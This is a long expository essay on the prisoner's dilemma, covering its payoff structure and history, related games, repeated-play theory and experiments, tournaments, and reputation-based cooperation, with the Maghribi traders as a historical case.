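# The prisoner's dilemma: whether trust or enforcement can sustain cooperation, from criminal groups to rival AI developers

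## The one-shot game and what trust and enforcement mean

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or to defect, meaning betray the other, without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950, and it has since become the standard example in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. According to Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2015), scholars have used it to model subjects including arms control, climate change, vaccination and standing up at sporting events.

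People often cooperate even when they could gain by cheating. Traders can take their disputes to court, but smuggling continues even though smugglers can't. The companies that build the most capable AI models have a related problem. Some say they would slow down if their rivals did, but each has reason to wonder whether the rivals would. When players like these cooperate, they rely on either some kind of trust or some kind of enforcement, and it is hard to tell which without first defining the game precisely.

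### The payoff table

Call the players Row and Column. Each cell gives Row's payoff first and Column's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, here 5. R (reward) is each player's payoff when both cooperate, here 3. P (punishment) is each player's payoff when both defect, here 1. S (the "sucker's payoff") is the payoff for cooperating with a defector, here 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the basic game by the inequalities T > R > P > S.

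If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so it doesn't need to know what Column will do. Game theorists call such a move dominant. Column faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion, so both defect and get 1 each, even though they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

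Defecting is better for Row even if Row is unsure what Column will do. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability p, then cooperating is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p). Defecting is therefore better by 1 + p, which is positive for every p. This difference grows with p, so in this table Row expects to gain more from defecting the more confident Row is that Column will cooperate. Row needs to know only Row's own four payoffs, not Column's payoffs or whether Column is rational.

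Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. If both players defect, a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. If both cooperate, either player can go from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting.

Many writers add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which holds here because 6 > 5. It ensures that two players who meet repeatedly do better by cooperating every time than by taking turns exploiting each other. Taking turns would give each player 5 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5, compared with 3 from steady cooperation. If T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5, and steady cooperation would no longer be the best joint plan.

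A prisoner's dilemma doesn't have to involve a crime. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose owns a red cap and wants a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand theirs over. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. A swap is then worth 3 to each and not swapping is worth 1, while ending up with both caps is worth 4 and ending up with none is worth 0. With these payoffs, about the simplest trade two people could make is a prisoner's dilemma.

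### Where the game came from

Flood and Dresher worked at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to study military strategy. They wanted to know whether real people would reach the equilibrium the theory predicted. So in January 1950 they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play the same game a hundred times in a row for pennies, communicating only through their moves.

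*On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports the original game's payoffs, which differed between the two players. In each round, if both cooperated, Row earned half a cent and Column earned one cent. If both defected, Row earned nothing and Column earned half a cent. If only Row defected, Row gained one cent and Column lost one; if only Column defected, Column gained two cents and Row lost one. Each player earned more by defecting whatever the other did, so defection was dominant for both.

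| Over 100 rounds | Row earns | Column earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect (the equilibrium) | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| Both always cooperate | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| What the two players earned | $0.40 | $0.65 |

Given the payoffs and the number of rounds, the totals of 40 and 65 cents are possible only if the players cooperated together in 60 of the 100 rounds and Column cooperated in exactly ten more rounds than Row. The economist Barkley Rosser tells a story, which Econlib (2013) reprinted, in which the mathematician tried cooperating first, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and cooperation broke down just before the end. This is an anecdote, but it would fit the totals if Williams was playing Column.

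Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people do not generally play equilibrium strategies, and *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to improve on the theory's predictions. John Nash, whose equilibrium they were testing, disagreed. He wrote that the players had played one long game, in which each could react to what the other had done, rather than a hundred separate games. In a version without a known last round, he added, defecting every time would no longer be the only equilibrium. He thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason backwards from the end. He was surprised that the pair had cooperated so little, and wrote, "One would have thought them more rational." He suggested testing the theory properly by rotating the opponents and hiding everyone's choices until the trials were over.

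Flood and Dresher printed Nash's comments but kept their own interpretation. I think most game theorists would now agree that Nash had the stronger argument, at least on what the experiment could show about a single game.

In the experiment *A Continuous Dilemma*, cooperation was close to zero in sessions where each pair met only once. Cooperation was considerably higher in other one-shot experiments, including one with prison inmates.

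The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of the prisoners in May 1950 to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reproduces the text of his one-page handout. The police hold two men separately on a joint charge. If one confesses and the other doesn't, the confessor gets a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither does, both go free. The payoffs are therefore T = 1, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −2, which is the order a prisoner's dilemma requires, and staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect. Tucker usually gets credit for the name as well, but his handout was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", and the name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in a 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard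 Raiffa.

### Why a promise changes nothing

Suppose the two suspects had sworn beforehand never to talk to the police. In the table with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Column's promise can affect only what Row expects Column to do. Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if Column keeps the promise, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if Column breaks it. Row therefore defects whether or not Row believes the promise, and Column defects for the same reason. For a promise to matter, breaking it has to lower a player's payoff in a way that the table does not yet include.

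Amadae regards this as a defect of the theory. She argues that game theorists leave out commitment, fair play and keeping one's word as motives, so their players would defect even if guaranteed that the other would cooperate. She contrasts them with an "assurance seeker", who would gladly stay silent if sure that the partner would too, and confesses only out of fear.

The usual reply is that the payoffs should already cover everything a player cares about. *The continued misuse of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes teachers for blurring the difference between years in jail and what the prisoners value, since most people would feel bad about selling out a friend. If guilt takes 3 points off Row's payoff for betraying a cooperator, that payoff (T) falls from 5 to 2, below the 3 for mutual cooperation, and Row is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. This reply preserves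 the logic, but it means we have to know what two people want, and not just their prison terms or profits, to tell whether they are in the dilemma.

### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

Swapping two payoffs that are next to each other in the players' ranking turns the prisoner's dilemma into a different game. Three of these games come up often in arguments about real conflicts.

In a **stag hunt**, R > T and P > S. The name comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Swapping T and R gives:

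| Stag hunt | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate if the other will, and to defect if the other will not. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these numbers, Row does better to cooperate whenever the chance that Column will cooperate is above one in three. A promise can help here, since Column has no reason to break it if Row keeps to it. Amadae's assurance seeker is playing this game. But if Row has stag-hunt payoffs and Column has those of the prisoner's dilemma, Column will defect, and Row will too if Row knows this.

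In **chicken**, T > R and S > P. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves (cooperates) loses face, but if neither swerves they crash. Swapping P and S gives:

| Chicken | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In this game, a convincing threat helps a player more than a promise does, because if Column is certain that Row will defect, Column does best to cooperate and get 1 instead of 0.

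In **deadlock**, defection is dominant and P > R, so the players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Swapping R and P gives:

| Deadlock | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

There is no dilemma here at all. A treaty that bound both players to cooperate would cost each of them 2 points.

An observer who sees two parties defecting can't tell from that alone whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock, because mutual defection is an equilibrium in all three. The remedy depends on which game they are in. Reassurance may be enough in a stag hunt, but it is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs have to change.

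### Trust, self-enforcement and outside enforcement

Trust means cooperating because one expects the other player to cooperate, without a guarantee that they will. *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, an early experimental study by Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, treats cooperation as a sign of trust and defection as a sign of suspicion. That reading fits a stag hunt better than a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a player who is completely sure of the other's cooperation still gains 2 by defecting. Defection in the dilemma may therefore come from greed as easily as from suspicion. Trust is enough for cooperation only if both players would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

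A self-enforcing agreement is one that players keep without any outside enforcer, because whoever breaks it would lose future cooperation. It can hold without goodwill between the players, but they must interact again, which the one-shot game rules out. *The unregulated common property*, a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, applies the idea to shared natural resources. It argues that the familiar story of users stripping a common resource bare is too pessimistic, partly because the story has them meeting only once, whereas people who deal with each other repeatedly can punish overuse themselves.

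Outside enforcement means that someone other than the two players penalizes defection. If a court fines every defection 3 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 2 points instead of 5, and defecting against a defector yields −2 instead of 1. Cooperation then becomes the dominant move, as it would with any fine above 2 points. The players don't need to trust each other or expect to play again, but they must believe that the court will detect and punish defection.

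All three can produce the same behaviour for years, and the difference shows only when circumstances change. If a business partner turns dishonest on the last deal before retirement, the prospect of future deals had probably kept him honest, whereas turning dishonest the week the courts close suggests that he had been honest because of legal enforcement.

A "defector" here means a player who would defect whenever it paid. Such a player may cooperate for a lifetime under an arrangement that keeps defection from paying. Other people value cooperation for itself or care how the other player fares, so their payoffs differ from those in the table from the start. Someone who values each point the other player gets at half a point of their own has the payoffs of a game of chicken: 4.5 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting while the other cooperates, 2.5 for cooperating while the other defects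 and 1.5 for mutual defection. Someone who values the other's points as much as their own will cooperate whatever the other does.

The two kinds of player are not easy to tell apart, because a defector with a reputation to protect also behaves well. To separate them, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, compared one-shot with finitely repeated games. A player who will never meet the same partner again has no reputation to build with them, so cooperation in the one-shot games must have some other source, such as altruism. A minority of steady cooperators may also matter a lot to the rest of a group. In an experiment by Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), summarised by Decision Science News, players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma earned 84% of the most they could have earned together, with no punishment scheme and no choice of partners. The researchers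 attributed this to "resilient cooperators", so their explanation applies only to groups that have enough of them.

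## Repeated play between the same two players

When the same two players meet many times, each can respond to what the other did earlier. If one defects, the other may punish it in later rounds, and whether that is enough to prevent defection depends on how much weight players give to those rounds.

Game theorists use the discount factor, written δ, to measure how much future points are worth now. It is a number between 0 and 1. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, a point in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. A low δ may mean a player is impatient, or the game will probably end soon. If the game continues after each round with probability 0.9, and the players don't mind waiting, then δ is 0.9 and the game lasts ten rounds on average. Three points in every round are worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).

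### Grim trigger and tit for tat

The harshest response to a defection is to defect forever. A player using this strategy, called grim trigger, cooperates until the other player defects. Suppose Column plays this way, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Row can cooperate and get 3 in every round, or defect and get 5 once and 1 in every round after that. Defecting therefore gains Row 2 points now but loses 2 in each later round. Those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least as large as the gain if δ is at least 0.5.

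| δ | Average number of rounds | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30.0 | 14.0 |

With other payoffs, cooperating is worth R/(1 − δ) and defecting is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threat is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by stopping alone. So two players who don't care about each other can keep an agreement without a court, even if they expect to play only two rounds.

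Tit for tat is milder. A player who uses it cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the round before. This lets Row defect once and go back to cooperating. Row gains 2 points by defecting (T − R), then loses 3 in the next round (R − S), when Column retaliates and Row gets 0 instead of 3. To deter this, 3δ must be at least 2, or in general

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

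which is 2/3 here. Row could also defect in every round, but a δ of 0.5 is enough to rule that out, as with grim trigger. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat player is worth 7.5 points, whereas defecting every other round is worth 7.8.

Tit for tat also has a credibility problem. Suppose Column defects by mistake. If Row retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and Row's payoffs alternate between 5 and 0, starting with 5, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²). If Row ignores the mistake, Row gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ). Ignoring it is better whenever δ is above 2/3. The threat of retaliation deters only players who are about this patient or more so, and such players would do better not to carry it out.

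### The folk theorem

Always defecting remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, since nobody gains by cooperating with someone who never will. But there are many other equilibria. According to the folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pair of average payoffs that is possible given the table, as long as each player gets more than the 1 point a round they could guarantee themselves.

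Some of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose Row defects in every second round while Column always cooperates, and both defect forever if either departs from the pattern. Row averages 4 points per round and Column 1.5. Column accepts this because permanent defection would give it only 1 point per round. The pattern is an equilibrium at any δ of 0.85 or more.

Taking turns exploiting each other is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.25, while steady cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.5. The player being exploited gives up only 1 point and gets 5 in the next round. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó ran laboratory games with two payoff tables, one that allowed steady cooperation as an equilibrium and one that allowed only turn-taking. Both players cooperated in the same round more often with the first table, and there was some evidence of turn-taking with the second.

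The theorem therefore shows that cooperation can last, but not that it will happen. The economist Jean Tirole called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches" (cited in Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*). Economists have often dealt with the problem by assuming that players will settle on the best equilibrium available, but the experiments described below give this little support.

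### A known last round

All of this depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both players defect then. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens, defecting in round nine brings no later punishment, so they defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so two players who reason this way never cooperate.

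David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt about what kind of opponent each player faces can make cooperation last for a number of rounds in equilibrium (explained in Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017, *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

As a rough example with the usual payoffs, consider a ten-round game in which Row suspects that Column may be a committed reciprocator, who returns cooperation to the very end even when defecting would score more. If Row is right, Row gets 30 points by cooperating throughout and 14 by defecting throughout. If Column instead always defects, Row gets 9 points by cooperating once and then defecting, compared with 10 by defecting from the start. Row stands to gain 16 points or lose 1, so cooperating makes sense if the chance that Column is a reciprocator is above 1 in 17, or about 6%.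 In a hundred-round game, the threshold falls to 1 in 197.

A selfish Column then has a reason to act like a reciprocator. As soon as Column defects, Row knows that Column is not a reciprocator and defects from then on, so Column does better by cooperating until the game is nearly over. Neither player has to be a reciprocator, as long as each thinks the other might be.

Real players do learn to defect near the end, but slowly. Embrey and colleagues had students at New York University play 20 or 30 games each, with a new random partner for every game. Each game lasted four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation easier or harder. In the eight-round games with easier payoffs, cooperation in the first round rose with experience to nearly 90%, while cooperation in the last rounds fell. The students increasingly cooperated up to some round and then defected for the rest of the game,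 and with practice they switched earlier. In the eight-round games, cooperation dropped after about six rounds at first and after four or five by the end of the session. Even in the thirtieth game, the drop did not start in the first round.

Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from it, rather than because people can't reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs that made cooperation equally risky in a harder eight-round game and an easier four-round game. Cooperation in the first round was about the same in both, mostly between 40% and 60%. Knowing which round is last still makes a difference, since Dal Bó found significantly less cooperation in games of fixed length than in games that ended at random after the same number of rounds on average.

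### Axelrod's tournaments and their critics

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments to find out which strategies do well in the repeated game. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, 14 game theorists submitted strategies for the first, which had a fixed number of rounds. The second drew 62 entries, some from people who saw it announced in magazines for users of small computers. Its matches continued after each round with probability 0.99654, for an expected length of about 289 rounds. Anatol Rapoport won both tournaments with tit for tat, the simplest program entered.

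Axelrod concluded that a good strategy never defects first, retaliates when the other player defects, forgives afterwards, and doesn't try to score more than its partner. Tit for tat can't outscore anyone in a single match, because a player using it defects only after the partner has done so. It won on total points through mutual cooperation with many partners.

But the ranking depended on which other programs entered. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. In the second, it did much worse than tit for tat because more aggressive programs exploited its tolerance of single defections. In a 2004 rerun, a team from Southampton University took the top three places by entering 60 programs that could recognise one another from their opening moves. When two of them met, one let the other exploit it for the rest of the match.

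Tit for tat also performs badly when players make errors. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident happens, and each averages 2.5 points instead of 3. That second accident may restore cooperation or leave both players defecting. If accidental cooperation is as likely as accidental defection, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its rounds in each cell of the table and averages 2.25 points, however rare the errors are.

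Generous tit for tat avoids much of this damage by sometimes cooperating after a defection. But a player who forgives too often can be exploited. If a player forgives a fraction f of defections, a partner who defects once gains 2 points and then expects to lose 3(1 − f), so for very patient players f can't be above one third without making defection worthwhile.

A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and changes a move that earned 1 or 0. After one accidental defection, both players defect for one round and then return to cooperation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1993 that the strategy did well in simulations. Against someone who always defects, however, it cooperates every other round and earns 0 in those rounds. It is also not quite an equilibrium with these payoffs, because a player who defects gains 2 points now and loses only 2 points one round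 later.

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found a more surprising group of strategies, which let one player fix the relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. Some of them are extortionate. Suppose Row cooperates with these probabilities, depending on the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that Row cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only Row cooperated | 1/2 |
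| Only Column cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

In the long run, Row's average score then exceeds 1 by three times as much as Column's does. Column's best response is to cooperate every time, which earns Column 1.91 points a round and Row 3.73, so a willingness to cooperate in a long relationship doesn't guarantee a fair share of the benefits. Column can refuse by always defecting, but then both get 1. They also get 1 each if both try this strategy.

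Tournaments show which strategies score well against a particular field, but not which ones people use. Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed experiments on this second question and found that always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat accounted for most behaviour when players could see each other's moves. Win-stay, lose-shift was never common.

### When players can't see each other's moves

Players in these examples always know whether the other has defected. In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a case in which they don't. Several firms each choose their output, and all would profit from keeping it low and prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produced. A low price may mean that a rival has cheated, or only that demand was weak.

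If the firms ignored low prices, a firm could cheat without being punished. So they have to start a price war after a low price even when they are all fairly sure that nobody cheated. Dal Bó and Fréchette stress that when players can see each other's moves, an effective threat never has to be carried out, whereas with imperfect information, punishment is a normal part of cooperation.

For example, suppose two firms have the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, and the price is low in 10% of rounds when both hold back and in 60% when one overproduces. After every low price, both firms overproduce for four rounds before holding back again. Each firm loses about 4.7 points from such a price war, counted from the round before it starts. Overproducing raises the chance of a war by 50 percentage points, so it reduces the firm's expected payoff by about 2.4 points, more than the 2 points the firm gains. With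 a three-round war, each firm would lose 3.9 points, so the expected loss from overproducing would be just under 2 points, slightly too little to deter it.

Under this arrangement no firm cheats, yet the firms spend 4 rounds out of every 14 in price wars. They average 2.4 points a round instead of 3. Better information would raise their average, because they could punish cheating more reliably and start fewer price wars by mistake.

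In experiments, people respond to uncertainty by becoming more patient with each other. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) ran games in which the computer reversed each player's choice with a probability of one in eight, and players saw the altered choice but not the intended one. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, tit for tat and more complicated strategies that wait before punishing, or that return to cooperation afterwards, accounted for 74% of the behaviour in these games, compared with 47% in a version without errors. Some players waited for two or three apparent defections in a row before retaliating. Uncertainty did not reduce payoffs in this experiment, though it did in another, where players saw only a noisy signal of their partners' choices.

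### How cooperation gets started

The threshold of 0.5 for grim trigger applies when Row already knows Column will cooperate. If Column is a stranger, Row has to consider that Column may always defect. The table below gives the total value of a game with δ = 0.75 when each player chooses between grim trigger and always defecting.

| | Column plays grim trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
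| **Row plays grim trigger** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **Row always defects** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

Repetition has turned the game into a stag hunt, where the outcome depends on trust, which was useless in a single round. Compared with defecting, Row gains 4 points by cooperating if Column is cooperative and loses 1 if Column defects, so Row should cooperate if the chance that Column is cooperative is above 20%.

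Suppose Row has no idea which strategy Column will follow and treats the two as equally likely. Cooperation is then the safer bet if

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S),

which is 0.6 with the usual payoffs. Game theorists call cooperation "risk dominant" when it passes this test. S matters here, although it played no part in the condition for grim trigger, because Row now has to worry about being the only one to cooperate.

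When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation can last but isn't the safer choice. At δ = 0.55, two players who already expect each other to cooperate have no reason to stop, but two strangers would each need to be about 69% sure that the other will cooperate before trying it. The threat of losing future cooperation doesn't give them that confidence, since someone who expects the other to defect has no future cooperation to lose. A self-enforcing agreement therefore needs some trust to start, even if self-interest is enough to sustain it afterwards. The trust required falls as the future becomes more important, to 20% at δ = 0.75 and 6% at δ = 0.9, but never to zero.

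The evidence supports this fairly well. Researchers test it by telling players that a game will continue after each round with a fixed probability, which serves as δ. Early results were disappointing. When Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised that probability from 0.105 to 0.895 in 1978, first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%. But their subjects played just one game under each condition, against a programmed opponent. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled later experiments in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices and could learn from several games. They estimated that, with the same payoffs and change in δ, cooperation would rise from 20% to 81% among people playing their fifteenth game.

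Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had already studied the effect of experience. Their 266 students at New York University played between 23 and 77 games each, with a random partner for each game. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12, while R and δ varied between sessions. The table orders the six combinations of R and δ by how confident a player needed to be that the other would cooperate.

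| R | δ | Confidence needed | Cooperation in the first round of a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.75 | 16% | 85% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 27% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 38% | 39% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 72% | 19% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 81% | 26% |
| 32 | 0.5 | No amount is enough | 10% |

Cooperation could be an equilibrium in five of the six cases, but it was common only where players needed little confidence in each other. The differences grew with experience. Where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, it fell from 29% in games that began in the first ten rounds of a session to about 6% in games that began about a hundred rounds later. Where it could be an equilibrium but wasn't the safer choice, it fell from 31% to 22%. Where it was the safer choice, it rose from 47% to 71%.

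Passing the 0.6 test does not guarantee cooperation. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was the safer bet, players cooperated less in the last game than in the first. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko think it is still unclear exactly what determines cooperation in these games. The players were also mostly students playing for small sums, so the percentages may not apply to firms or smugglers with more at stake.

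Kindness doesn't seem to explain much of why some players cooperate more than others. In one experiment in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, people who gave away more money in a separate task were more likely to cooperate, but only when cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium. When it could, their generosity had no detectable effect, and most players said they cooperated mainly to earn the most points in the long run.

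Players' expectations of their partners probably mattered more. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players to predict their partners' moves. The predictions were generally accurate, but players differed considerably in which strategies they thought their partners were following. Experience also affects how people treat their next partner. In the pooled data, players whose last partner had started by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to start the next game by cooperating, even though that game was usually with someone else. Players were also more likely to cooperate after a long game than after a short one, although chance alone had determined its length.

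## Reputation when partners change

Two players who keep meeting can punish each other for cheating. But in a large town or an online market, a cheat may never deal with the same victim again, so the victim can't retaliate. Punishment then has to come from the cheat's later partners, who need a reason to punish someone who has never harmed them.

### Punishment by strangers

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori showed that players who change partners over time can sustain cooperation even if each knows only what happened in their own past games.

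Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, use the term contagion strategy for a rule under which each player cooperates until somebody defects against them, then defects against everybody. If Row cheats a stranger, the stranger starts defecting, and so do the stranger's victims. Eventually the defection reaches the people Row has to deal with.

Suppose four players pair up at random in every round, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After Row cheats once, there are two defectors. There is a two in three chance that both meet cooperators in the next round, in which case all four players defect from the third round on. Row does better not to cheat if δ is at least 0.69, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger between two fixed partners. Players in larger groups must be more patient for cooperation to last, because the punishment takes longer to reach Row. The number of defectors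 can at most double each round, so defection takes at least seven rounds to spread through a group of 100.

An accidental defection has the same effect as a deliberate one. The victim starts defecting too, and before long nobody is cooperating. If each of 100 players defects by mistake once in every thousand rounds, the group can expect its first mistake after about ten rounds. Some victims may also decide not to retaliate. If T were barely above R, a patient victim would do better to keep cooperating and delay the collapse.

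Kandori's second result assumes that each player carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which the community updates by a fixed rule. The folk theorem then holds again, so the community can reach any outcome that benefits everyone.

Under a simple rule of this kind, a player who cheats carries a bad label for one round. The next partner may defect against the cheat without getting a bad label, and the cheat must cooperate in that round to clear their own. A δ of 2/3 is then enough to deter cheating, the same as for tit for tat between two fixed partners. The new partner gains by punishing the cheat, earning 5 points instead of 3. An accidental defection leads to one bad round for the player who made it, and cooperation then resumes.

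### Indirect reciprocity

Biologists reached a similar idea by asking why people help strangers who can never return the favour. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) proposes a model that randomly pairs a donor with a recipient. The donor can give up an amount c to provide the recipient with a larger benefit b. Under this arrangement, called indirect reciprocity, any return comes later from someone else, who helps the donor because the donor has a record of helping.

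With b = 3 and c = 1, two players who each had to decide whether to help the other would be in a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Now suppose everyone helps unless they know that the recipient refused to help at the last opportunity. A player who refuses saves 1 point. The next donor knows about the refusal with probability q, and in that case withholds 3 points. Refusing therefore costs 3q on average, and helping is worthwhile only if q is above one third. In general, cooperation can last only if

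q > c/b.

The players also need enough rounds for their records to matter. Nowak and Sigmund found that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). Each player is the donor in about half the rounds.

| Chance of knowing a partner's record (q) | Average number of rounds must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 11 |
| One third or less | No number is enough |

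Knowing everyone's record is harder in a large group. In one set of computer simulations, about ten randomly chosen players observed each interaction, whatever the size of the group. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Cooperation also rose and fell over time. When almost everyone was cooperating, players who helped indiscriminately did as well as those who checked records, and could become more common by chance. Defectors then spread by exploiting them, until players who checked records drove the defectors out again.

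People in laboratory experiments reward strangers for having helped others. In an experiment that Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski reported in 2000, 79 Swiss students could give another student 4 francs at a cost to themselves of 1 or 2 francs. The students knew that the recipient would never have a chance to repay them. They still gave often, and they gave more to recipients who had been generous to others.

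### Justified refusals

Nowak and Sigmund gave each player a score that rises by one for helping and falls by one for refusing. The flaw, as they pointed out, is that a player loses a point for refusing to help a cheat, just as they would for refusing to help an honest person. Anyone who cares about their own score should therefore help cheats too, and then nobody punishes the cheats.

The economist Robert Sugden had already described a better rule in 1986, based on what he called standing. A player loses good standing by refusing to help someone in good standing, but not by refusing to help someone in bad standing. Under a stricter rule, which later researchers named stern judging, a player also loses good standing by helping someone in bad standing.

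| What the donor does | Simple score | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a player with a good record | Up | Good | Good |
| Refuses a player with a good record | Down | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a player with a bad record | Up | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a player with a bad record | Down | Good | Good |

Both repairs require more information, because an observer judging a refusal has to know the recipient's record at the time as well as what the donor did. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because he cheated someone last week. Dave sees the refusal but never heard about the cheating, so he thinks Ann is in the wrong and refuses to help her. Anyone who thinks well of Ann will now think badly of Dave. This gap in Dave's knowledge can set off a chain of refusals, much as one accident does under a contagion strategy. These rules are reliable only if everyone works from roughly the same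 record.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Historians know them mainly from letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue. A merchant would send goods to an agent in a distant port, who could easily steal some of the proceeds and blame the market.

In papers published in 1989 and 1993, the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the traders dealt with this by forming a coalition. They hired agents from within the group, wrote to each other about how the agents behaved, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. An agent could cheat a known cheat without being punished, an exception that simple scores lack. On Greif's account, an agent in Sicily stayed honest because if he stole from one merchant in Cairo, he would lose the business of all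 the others.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this in 2012. They reread the letters Greif had cited and found no good evidence that the whole group ever boycotted a cheat. They also pointed to merchants who took disputes to court and did business with outsiders, which they thought inconsistent with a closed coalition that enforced its own rules. They argued that the traders, like merchants elsewhere, relied on both the law and informal pressure.

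Greif replied in the same journal that Edwards and Ogilvie had misread their sources and chosen unrepresentative examples. He said many of their court cases concerned matters, such as inheritance, that had to go through a court anyway. He counted references to legal action across hundreds of documents and concluded that courts played only a marginal part in controlling agents abroad.

The small number of recorded boycotts doesn't settle the question, because a threat that works rarely has to be carried out. For the same reason, Greif's theory is hard to confirm from the letters. The traders clearly cared about their reputations, but it is much less certain that the whole group acted together to punish cheats. Courts also existed, so it is hard to say how the traders would have behaved without them.

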